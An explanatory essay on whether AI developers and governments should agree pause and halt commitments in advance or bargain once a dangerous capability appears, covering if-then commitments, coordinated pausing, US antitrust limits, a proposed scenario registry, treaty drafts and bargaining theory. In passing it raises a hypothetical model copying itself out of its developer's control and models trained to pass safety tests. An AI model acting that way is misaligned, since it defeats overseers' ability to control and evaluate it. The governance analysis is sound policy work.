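# Pre-negotiated commitments and crisis bargaining among AI developers and governments

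## What can be agreed beforehand and what is left to the crisis

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models pose some dangers that no single company or government can remove. If one company stops work on a hazardous system while its competitors continue, the hazard is only slightly delayed. Companies and governments therefore have to act jointly, which requires agreeing on who does what, for how long, and how the others can verify it. They can settle these terms in advance and carry them out when the danger appears, or wait and negotiate once they see what they are facing. Terms written early may not fit the danger that appears, while talks that begin late may not finish in time to address it.

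An example will help define the terms. Suppose a frontier developer tests a new model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks from start to finish without supervision. Two rivals are weeks behind. The developer's safeguards are not good enough for a release, and it does not know what the rivals will do with their own models.

The test result opens the *window*, the limited period, starting at the first clear sign of danger, in which joint action can still change the outcome. If the three companies begin to discuss a halt only now, they are in *crisis bargaining*, which means negotiating the terms of joint action after the window has opened. The *default outcome* is what happens if they agree on nothing. In this case, the first developer probably hurries its release to keep its lead, and the rivals follow. *Deadlock* is the failure to reach any agreement before the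 window closes. It can occur even if nobody wants the default outcome, because three companies that all prefer a halt can still fail to agree on whether it should last one month or six.

The alternative is a *conditional commitment*, a promise made beforehand to take a stated action if a stated condition occurs. A year earlier the companies might have promised a *coordinated pause*, a halt to specified AI work by several developers, each relying on the others to halt too. The typical weakness of such promises is *misfit*, a gap between the crisis the parties planned for and the crisis that arrives. For example, the promise might cover only public releases when the dangerous model is already in use inside the company that built it. The parties can then try *renegotiation*, changing the terms by consent once they know the facts. They would again be bargaining inside the window, but they would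 start from an existing text.

### How fast the positions change

Leading AI developers commonly have rivals who are weeks behind them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 standard tests into one index of model capability. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 models to lead it, between February 2024 and June 2026, each led for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

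The figure is imprecise because Epoch AI counts any rise in score as a change of leader, including some rises smaller than the measurement error. It also counts models rather than companies. When OpenAI's o1 displaced its o1-mini, that counted as a change of leader, although OpenAI kept the lead, which it held for more than six months in all. Even so, the field is close. In the same data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with error ranges that overlap almost completely.

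Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. New capabilities can also affect the world quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. In June, 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These figures don't measure a window, whose length depends on the danger, but they give a sense of what would be lost during six weeks of talks.

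### The five parts of a commitment

A complete conditional commitment has a trigger, an action, a check on compliance, a consequence for breach and a rule for revision. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the fullest worked example. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and discloses a financial interest in two of the companies it concerns.

The *trigger* is the condition that activates the commitment, together with the party or test that decides whether it has been met. In Karnofsky's example, the condition is a model whose advice could give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers give the model easier tasks. Failure on those is some reassurance, but success doesn't settle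 whether the model has the dangerous capability. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the action starts when tests indicate the capability is near. In the running example, companies with nothing prepared would at least not have to describe a future capability, but they would have to agree on whether a reported one is real. Only the leader can run the test, and a general halt would preserve the leader's advantage, so the rivals have a reason to doubt the result.

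The *action* in Karnofsky's example sets two conditions. The developer may release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous help, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can meet neither condition must neither release the model nor keep it. The three companies in the running example would be bargaining over a halt, with more money at stake. The leader stays ahead if all three stop on the same day, but loses its lead if it stops alone. Every date and every exemption for "safe" work moves money from one company to another, and by then each company knows whether it would gain or lose.

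Checking compliance requires inspectors, access to other people's trade secrets and some idea of what a violation would look like. Karnofsky expected the long-run success of such commitments to depend on whether a body of qualified outside auditors emerged. Even willing parties need time to arrange these checks. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies later accepted 31 December as the date for hiring an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The three months between signing and that date are about twice the median time that a model holds the lead.

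The one *consequence of breach* that companies can always impose is to resume their own work, but that defeats the purpose of the agreement. Fines or the loss of a licence require a contract or statute already in place before the breach. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. In the long run, he looks to regulation and probably international coordination.

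The *rule for revision* settles who may change the terms and when the obligation ends. It may include an *escape clause*, a term that lets a party suspend its obligation under stated conditions. Karnofsky mentions a clause that frees a developer if an outsider that ignores the commitment is close to building a more capable model. In the running example, this clause could cancel the commitment from the first day if one of the two rivals never signed, because that rival is already close. Without the clause, though, the careful companies might never have signed. A deal struck during the crisis can use a cruder rule, such as a halt that expires after 30 days unless everyone extends it.

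Some parts of an agreement are harder to leave to a crisis than others. The trigger and the rule for revision become somewhat easier to agree on once the facts are known, but the action becomes harder because each party can now see what it would lose. Checks and penalties are the hardest to improvise, since they depend on people and legal powers that willing parties still could not put in place in two weeks. The order might be different for another kind of danger.

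### Who bargains with whom

An AI developer can halt its own work the same afternoon it decides to, but it cannot compel another developer to halt. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree among themselves. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges considers the related problem of how developers might keep their AI systems from fighting one another, and models it with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but each prefers a different one. If one visibly commits first, the other follows. If they choose at the same moment, they may end up at different concerts, and if they play repeatedly, each may hold out for the concert they prefer next time. Torges likens a close race between developers to the simultaneous version and concludes that coordination is nearly assured only when one developer is clearly ahead. A lead of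 a few weeks would not meet that condition.

A pause is harder than his game in one respect. A company that keeps training while the others halt may gain a great deal, whereas nobody gains by sitting alone at the wrong concert. Shared worry does not remove that temptation. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down, and its headline adds that putting this into practice is harder.

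**Developer with government.** A government can make an obligation binding and punish a breach, but it lacks knowledge. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, point out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to test frontier models, and they rely on the companies' own reports or on access the companies grant. The interests of government and developer overlap only in part. The government wants public safety and a growing domestic industry, while the developer wants freedom to sell. In the running example, the developer chooses when officials hear about the test result, unless an earlier agreement or law requires it to report.

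The American and Chinese governments can each give orders to their own companies, but no authority stands above both. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate by itself, and China cannot accept verification that opens confidential model weights and training processes to third parties. China's objection is to verification, so it would remain even if both governments wanted the same action. China's lag in AI, seven months on average, also divides them, because a simultaneous halt would keep China in second place and an American halt alone would give away the lead. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has nevertheless proposed a treaty between at least these two countries, with duties that begin once AI comes too close to escaping human control.

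The two governments have so far been much less specific with each other. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary described an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the American administration's term for AI). In public, at least, the understanding specifies an action but none of the other four parts.

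### Degrees of preparation

Between full improvisation and a commitment that runs by itself lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Preparation | What exists when the window opens | What the parties must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts and channels only | Names, telephone lines, some familiarity | All five parts |
| Drafted text | Wording that experts or one side have prepared | Whether to accept it, and the disputed terms |
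| Standby agreement | A text with a procedure for bringing it into effect | Whether to activate it, by joint consent |
| Commitment with human activation | A binding duty, and a named person or body to declare the trigger met | Nothing between the parties; the named body must decide |
| Automatic trigger | A binding duty tied to a measurement | Nothing, unless someone disputes the measurement |

The top row includes the line set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It also includes the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). As an example of a drafted text, Wilkinson and colleagues point to an American-led amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, which was ready for years before governments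 reached the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

The three companies in the running example could use almost the same wording for each of the remaining rows. They might sign a *standby agreement*, under which a 60-day halt begins only when all three say so, giving each a veto. They might instead bind themselves to halt when a named testing institute declares the danger real. Or they might tie the halt to a score on a fixed test, so that nobody has to make a decision.

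Banking already uses a version of that last arrangement. Regulators score the largest banks, and a bank that passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Regulators can calculate these scores from data that banks report on a schedule, but tests for dangerous AI capabilities are much less settled, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule such a capability out completely. Each step down the table removes a chance for one party to block the response and a chance for somebody to notice that the response is wrong.

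### Too little time or too little will

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that decision-makers in a crisis have little time to react and should not negotiate from scratch. Three companies and their governments would have five parts to settle, which is a lot to negotiate in that time. Early talks also have the advantage that developers cannot yet tell whom a given arrangement will favour. Torges argues that this should make it easier for them to accept one, because the value of avoiding disaster is plain to all of them while the division of gains is unclear. A year before the test result, each of the three companies could imagine itself as the leader or the laggard, but on the day of the result they know which they are.

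The opposing view is that only a crisis creates the will to agree. A promise to halt has a definite downside, but its benefit looks hypothetical until the danger is visible, so the parties with most to lose will sign only vague commitments. Wilkinson and colleagues accept much of this view too. They think rapid progress on global AI rules may become feasible only when inaction becomes too damaging, because crises speed up decisions and weaken vetoes. They say the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. A crisis also shows what the parties need to agree on. Karnofsky advocates early commitments but concedes that today's may come to look ill-conceived or irrelevant, and that risks nobody has thought of may matter more.

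He replies that some precautions, such as strong security for model weights, would help against many different dangers, including unforeseen ones. For those precautions, this weakens the objection that measures agreed beforehand may not fit the crisis. The objection still largely applies to a coordinated pause, whose scope and length depend on the case.

The argument from will has a timing problem. Governments agreed to the nuclear conventions only after the reactor had exploded. In the running example, there is a test result but no victims, and it is far from clear that an alarming evaluation report would move a government as a burning reactor did. If it does not, the will to agree will come after the window has closed. Harm does not always produce agreement either. Wilkinson and colleagues count COVID-19 as a crisis of ample scale and urgency that left little lasting international machinery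 behind, partly because governments fought over its origin and whom to blame.

One can expect a crisis to force change and still want governments to prepare beforehand. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that fatal AI mistakes will recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider, and in the same interview urged governments to "do this homework before paying a terrible price". Wilkinson and colleagues likewise want agreements drafted before a crisis and expect the crisis to get the parties to sign. Drafting early saves time on wording, but the parties must still settle who halts and for how long, which they could not do when they had more time.

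## Conditional commitments proposed for AI companies and governments

The plans published since 2023 differ mainly in whom they would bind. In some, each developer makes its own commitments. In others, developers commit to one another or to a common auditor, and a few plans are for governments. All of them leave some terms unsettled, which the parties would have to bargain over once the window had opened.

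### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives a template for such commitments. If a model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or even further development until it does. People can accept this promise without agreeing on how near the danger is. Someone who expects the capability within a year expects to need strong protections by then, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects the promise to require little beyond some tests. The promise is therefore fairly easy to obtain early, but it becomes burdensome once a test shows that a model has the capability.

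Most of the difficulty is in defining the trigger. Nobody can run a real weapon-making experiment to test a model, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. The most realistic is a laboratory exercise with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert play a future model and advise novices by chat, then turn the transcripts into automated tests. When he wrote in 2024, most testers used simpler tasks, such as biology and chemistry questions. A model may score low on a test because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or high because it had memorised similar questions. If a commitment specifies a capability but no test, the parties can still argue over the evidence when time is short.

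The protections against misuse are easier to test, because a developer can have outsiders attack its safeguards and count them as adequate only if the attackers fail.

The template covers only the company that adopts it. If all three companies in the running example had made the same promise, the leader would hold its model back while its rivals kept training. A few weeks later, the rivals' models would reach the same capability and they would have to hold back too. All three would stop without having agreed to stop together. This works only if they use the same tests and set the same capability level, and each would know that setting a slightly higher level would gain it some weeks of sales. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of this kind by 2024, though their approaches and details differed.

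Karnofsky also thinks conditional commitments suit disasters that somebody can prevent at an identifiable point, and work much less well for harm that builds up through many small incidents.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a five-step scheme in which a failed test at one company would stop work at all of them.

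1. A developer or an outside tester examines each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure from the developer, from a public announcement or through a third party. They then do the same with their own similar models.
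4. The developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Work resumes when the model passes a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting it higher than the danger threshold that started the pause.

The action is unusually detailed. Alaga and Schuett point out that nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are published, so participants would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models. But they leave both thresholds blank and don't define "similar", though they mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. Rivals have to stop only if their models are "similar", so in the running example a rival could argue that it may continue because its model is smaller than the leader's and built differently.

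Restarting development after a pause would also cause problems. Alaga and Schuett expect that, without a commitment or a law, the other developers will want to resume before the company whose model failed does. A rival that restarts while the leader is still repairing its model could take the lead within weeks.

The scheme has four proposed versions. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) analyzes how American antitrust law would treat each one, and the last column of the table follows that analysis.

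| Version | What binds the developers | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers themselves | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Intermediate |
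| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | A regulator | The regulator | Largely removed |

Alaga and Schuett rank voluntary pausing last and want the law to eventually require pausing. They doubt that developers would sign a pausing agreement, and note that a company that signed could pay the penalty and keep training. Penalties tied to revenue would make breaking the agreement more expensive, and cloud providers could cut off computing power during a pause.

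They favour the mutual auditor for the nearer term, because one body would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone. The companies would have to give that body power over decisions worth millions or even billions of dollars. Using several auditors would spread the power, but it would also make it harder to agree on a common threshold, and a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. The leading company also has a motive to raise a false alarm, since a pause holds its rivals back.

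Alaga and Schuett concede that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they claim. They cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This figure overstates the agreement, because the dispute is over what counts as sufficient. Letting developers inspect one another's work was among the least popular measures in the same survey, which is a difficulty for a pausing agreement that relies on developers to police each other.

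Several of the objections concern what happens during the pause. Developers might train models to pass the tests, or release a version that differs from the one the auditor saw. Some safety research also makes models more capable. If companies keep improving their methods on small models, capability may jump when large training runs resume.

Another objection is that Chinese companies would catch up during a pause. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought this concern was overblown because pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The argument about incentives is weaker now, given the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The argument about length still holds for a halt of a few weeks, which would use up little of a seven-month lead, but a six-month halt could use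 up most of it.

### Permission to pause

The companies may also need legal permission, which they could hardly obtain in two weeks. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They rule a few kinds illegal without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. As Felstead points out, a coordinated pause resembles such an agreement because each company would be promising its rivals to hold back its own products.

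Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, because its dangers fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow a lenient federal policy.

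Antitrust risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement with its competitors. Developers who sign a contract take the greatest risk, and the terms that make the contract work (notice, verification, penalties) would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, imagined that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem. Felstead considers the auditor version more defensible but not safe, since one company's failed test still reduces another company's output. A statute would largely remove the risk, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

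On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, writes that the complaint contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

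The plaintiffs claim harm because subscribers will get slower improvements for their money. They want damages and an order against joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training and release dates, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when that report appeared on 21 September.

AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own and do not object to companies asking for an exemption. They still use the request as evidence. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for one. According to Stan, the plaintiffs argue that this exchange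 shows the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

The case may fail because public support for an essay is very different from a contract with dates and limits. It still matters for how companies word their commitments. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under the plaintiffs' theory, a competitor that publicly agrees to such a statement may complete an agreement. A promise that depends only on what the company's own model can do, as in Karnofsky's template, carries less of that risk.

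Enforcement officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be shutting out competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him alongside Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who suggested that existing law already allows room for safety coordination. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

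Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, not output or strategic plans, and Mondaq cautions that it does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or release dates. The officials' view is therefore compatible with Felstead's. The three companies in the running example could probably tell one another what the test had found, but they would not know whether they were allowed to agree to stop.

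Practising lawyers draw the boundary in similar places. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that existing statutory protections only partly cover agreements to slow development.

A new antitrust exemption would meet political resistance. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has ruled out supporting one for companies this powerful, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. This suspicion is reasonable, since a broad exemption could protect ordinary collusion. A narrow one would need careful drafting and a vote in Congress, and the companies cannot count on getting either in time.

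Guidance from the agencies would be quicker than a statute. In July 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC were revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Woodward said the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidelines to cover AI threats. The matter was evidently still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

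Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific arrangement before they adopt it. Woodward promised a meeting to any frontier developer that asked for one, but said in September that none had, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A review of a written pausing scheme would at least show developers which terms the department would challenge, although it could not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

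### A register of plans

Disclosure is less demanding than a contract. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that existing company policies concentrate on preventing harm, leave the response to improvisation, and deal with each hazard separately. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Nobody could confidently say whether this was a disaster or a near miss, and he finds that current policies lack explicit triggers for it.

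He proposes a Scenario Response Registry under a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans, look for gaps and suggest changes.

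Each filer would thus choose its own trigger and action. To promote compliance, Mengesha suggests audits and regular exercises. A company could post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its declared trigger occurred. Good plans might earn lighter regulation or access to public computing resources. Exercises and real incidents would prompt revisions to the scenarios.

In the running example, the registry might have revealed a year earlier that the leader planned to hold a dangerous model back and that a rival planned to keep training. This would have been useful to know while there was still time to talk, but the authority could only have suggested that the rival change its plan. The three companies would have entered the crisis with accurate expectations of each other but without an agreement. Mengesha thinks transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially, and would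 rather have an imperfect mechanism soon than wait for a perfect one.

Mengesha also sees why companies would resist. Vague plans preserve bargaining power, and a published trigger limits what managers can do later. Some organisations may file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out. A detailed plan could also raise antitrust problems by disclosing future release dates to competitors. Mengesha would let the authority restrict who reads the filings, which might help, but companies cannot coordinate around plans they are not allowed to see.

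### Treaty texts, red lines and emergency powers

A government can order companies to stop without their consent, which avoids most of the antitrust problem. The difficulty is then getting governments to agree with each other. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend keeping treaty texts ready and set three conditions for a usable one. States must settle the core beforehand, including the main obligations, the wording, the means of implementation and the general approach to compliance. The text must be modular, so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis. Those who implement it must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms.

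The modules are a sensible way to reduce the risk that a pre-negotiated agreement won't fit the crisis, since a set of options will suit more crises than a single fixed text. But governments would have to agree on which modules to use, and a country might prefer whichever one restricted its rival most.

Wilkinson and colleagues also say that drafters can postpone difficult questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until states approve the treaty and bring it into force. This probably makes early drafting possible, because a government can help write a text without giving anything up. But it also means that governments must work out much of how to check compliance and respond to breaches during the crisis, and those parts take the longest to arrange. Two governments could enter a crisis having agreed on what counts as a dangerous training run but not on whether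 foreign inspectors may enter a data centre.

Red lines are a more modest tool. States would agree in advance that certain kinds or levels of AI risk are unacceptable, and a breach would trigger a limited protocol, such as threat reporting when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. Some international bodies could act within their existing mandates, without waiting for a new consensus among states. Someone would still have to establish that a breach occurred and who was responsible. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest joint investigations, though they accept that few findings convince everyone.

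Their domestic plan is more complete. They want emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies at short notice, impose temporary restrictions on operations and open channels to other governments, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. National AI safety institutes, which already have testing agreements with developers, would have a formal role in the response.

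If one such law covered all three companies in the running example, their government could stop them without their agreement. Each legislature would still have to write the conditions, so it would face the same problem of choosing a test. The law would also not stop a developer abroad.

Under the Existential Risk Observatory's proposed treaty, the American and Chinese governments would need a shared way to measure how close AI is to escaping human control. Karnofsky found it hard to specify a test for one weapons capability inside one company. Rival governments would have to agree on a test for something much broader, and each could suspect the other of wanting to declare the threshold reached when it was convenient.

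Governments that agreed on what would trigger a halt would still have to negotiate its terms. A three-month halt to repair safeguards needs different terms from one that lasts until researchers can reliably control much more capable systems. If companies keep buying chips during the halt, the first training run afterwards could be far larger than the one the halt prevented. The parties would also have to decide who may end the halt, since the leader and those behind will want it to end on different dates. Each government also needs to estimate how it would fare without a deal, because a country confident of winning the race will demand more for stopping.

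Governments could start with fewer terms if they planned for two deals. The first would be a rough deal, lasting perhaps three months, that relied on inspectors, satellites and intelligence services they already trust. Governments would use those months to negotiate a more durable second deal. Even the rough deal would need a list of the data centres it covers, which governments could start compiling now.

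## What bargaining and contract theory predict

A plan to make a rough deal now and a durable one later works only if the parties can reach the rough deal in time. Economists and political scientists have models of when bargainers settle quickly, when they hold out, and when a party keeps a promise that has become burdensome. Few of these models concern emergencies, and they apply to the three companies in the running example, or to the American and Chinese governments, only as far as their assumptions hold there.

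### Why rational parties might agree at once

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie until one accepts the other's proposal. Delay hurts both players, because each values a slice received next round at only a fraction δ of the same slice today. A patient player has a δ close to 1. Each player knows how patient the other is.

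A proposer in this game offers just enough to make the other player indifferent between accepting and waiting. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 2 could wait one round and get y, which is worth δ₂y today, so player 1 offers exactly that and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

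x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Player 2 accepts, so the players agree in the first round and lose nothing to delay. If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.8, player 1 gets 71 percent when proposing first and 64 percent when player 2 proposes first. Patience therefore matters more than the order of proposals. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006), a set of lecture notes with a short proof, points out that two equally patient players approach an even split as δ approaches 1. If each round instead costs the players a fixed amount, player 1 takes the whole pie when its cost per round is lower, however small the difference.

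Rival AI developers in the position of Rubinstein's players would have little need to prepare, because they would foresee how the talks must end and reach agreement on the first day. But Rubinstein's players get nothing until they agree, whereas AI companies can keep training and selling while they talk. Most of the harm from a dangerous release would also fall on outsiders, so a week of delay may do the companies little harm even if it greatly harms the public. A government order freezing the disputed work during the talks would bring the companies' situation closer to Rubinstein's model.

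Ray shows that the unique prediction also disappears with three or more players. Suppose everyone expects that a player who makes an improper proposal will end up with nothing, and that whoever rejects it can claim the whole pie in the next round. With three players, these expectations are self-fulfilling whenever δ is above one half, and they can support almost any division, including wasteful ones. For three companies, then, the theory no longer rules out delay, though it does not predict it.

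### Bluffing about the cost of a halt

The players in the running example also know different things. The leader knows how its model performed, and each rival knows how close its own model is and how much it would lose from a halt. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies the simplest case of this kind, in which one seller and one buyer bargain over one object. Each knows their own value for the object but has only a probability distribution for the other's. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap.

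Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, without outside money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a sale happens every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, as long as both are free to walk away. The seller gains by exaggerating the object's value and the buyer by understating it, so some worthwhile deals fail. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent procedure in which both sides honestly report their values to a coordinator. Checking these honest procedures is therefore enough to prove the result for every set of bargaining rules.

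In their worked example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best possible procedure, each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Both sides shade their prices to get a better deal, so they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. That blocks 44 percent of the worthwhile trades. The blocked trades are the ones with the smallest gains, so the parties lose only about 16 percent of the total possible gain. An outsider could make every worthwhile trade happen by paying a subsidy of one sixth, which equals the entire expected gain from trade.

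Unlike this object, a halt can be longer or shorter, and the companies' values are not independent because they all face the same hazard. The condition about overlapping ranges is more useful. If everyone knew that the danger was worse for each company than any possible harm from halting, the ranges would not overlap and the theorem would not apply. It does apply when a test result is ambiguous and a rival can plausibly claim that a halt would hurt it more than the danger would. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also shows that the impossibility depends on an assumption about preferences. If the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices enough, they can trade efficiently despite private information. Companies that fear for their survival may be that risk-averse, though executives used to betting on new models may not be.

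Private information is also a reason to set terms beforehand. If an earlier agreement has fixed the price, each side can only say yes or no, and bluffing no longer improves its terms. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, finds that the parties then lose at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the example with values between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 0.5 secures 75 percent of the possible gains, compared with 84 percent under the best bargaining procedure. A fixed price of 0.9 secures only 27 percent. Similarly, agreeing in advance to a 60-day halt would sacrifice little of the possible gains if 60 days were about right, and much more if the danger required a week or a year.

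### Holding out for the better deal

Parties may delay agreement even if they hide nothing from each other. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) modelled two states that must agree on one of two deals and then comply with it. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. Each waits for the other to give in, which economists call a war of attrition, and while they wait, both are worse off than they would be under either deal.

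Suppose state 1 receives x a year under its preferred deal and a smaller amount, y, under the other. State 2 receives 1 − x or 1 − y. Without a deal, the states lose c₁ and c₂ a year. Both discount the future at a rate r, and a low r means that they care a lot about later years. In the equilibria that involve delay, each side has a constant chance of giving in at any moment, and this chance leaves the other side indifferent between waiting and conceding. If they do not settle at the start, the expected time to agreement is

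(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

The wait is longer if the two deals differ more, and shorter if having no deal is more painful. It also grows as the discount rate r falls, because a state that cares more about later years gains more from the better deal over time and loses less by conceding next month instead of today. In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal is 20 percent better than the worse one and the states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. That is reasonable for trade talks but far too slow for a danger that will be irreversible in six weeks. The model also has faster equilibria, and it does not determine which one the parties will play.

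Complying with the deal is the next problem. A state that cheats gains a a year, where a is greater than 1, until the other side can detect the cheating and respond, which takes a time Δ. Both then stop cooperating for good. A state that receives z a year from the deal will comply if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

A low r makes this condition easier to meet, because the state loses more if the deal collapses. Patience therefore makes a deal easier to enforce but slower to reach. Suppose, for illustration, that the two possible deals are worth 0.6 and 0.4 to state 1, that each side loses 1 a year without a deal, and that a cheater gains 2 a year. If r is 0.1, the expected wait for an agreement is almost nine months, but the deal survives even if it takes six years to catch a cheat. If r is 1, the expected wait is 26 days, but the deal survives only if the other side can catch a cheat within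 about seven and a half months.

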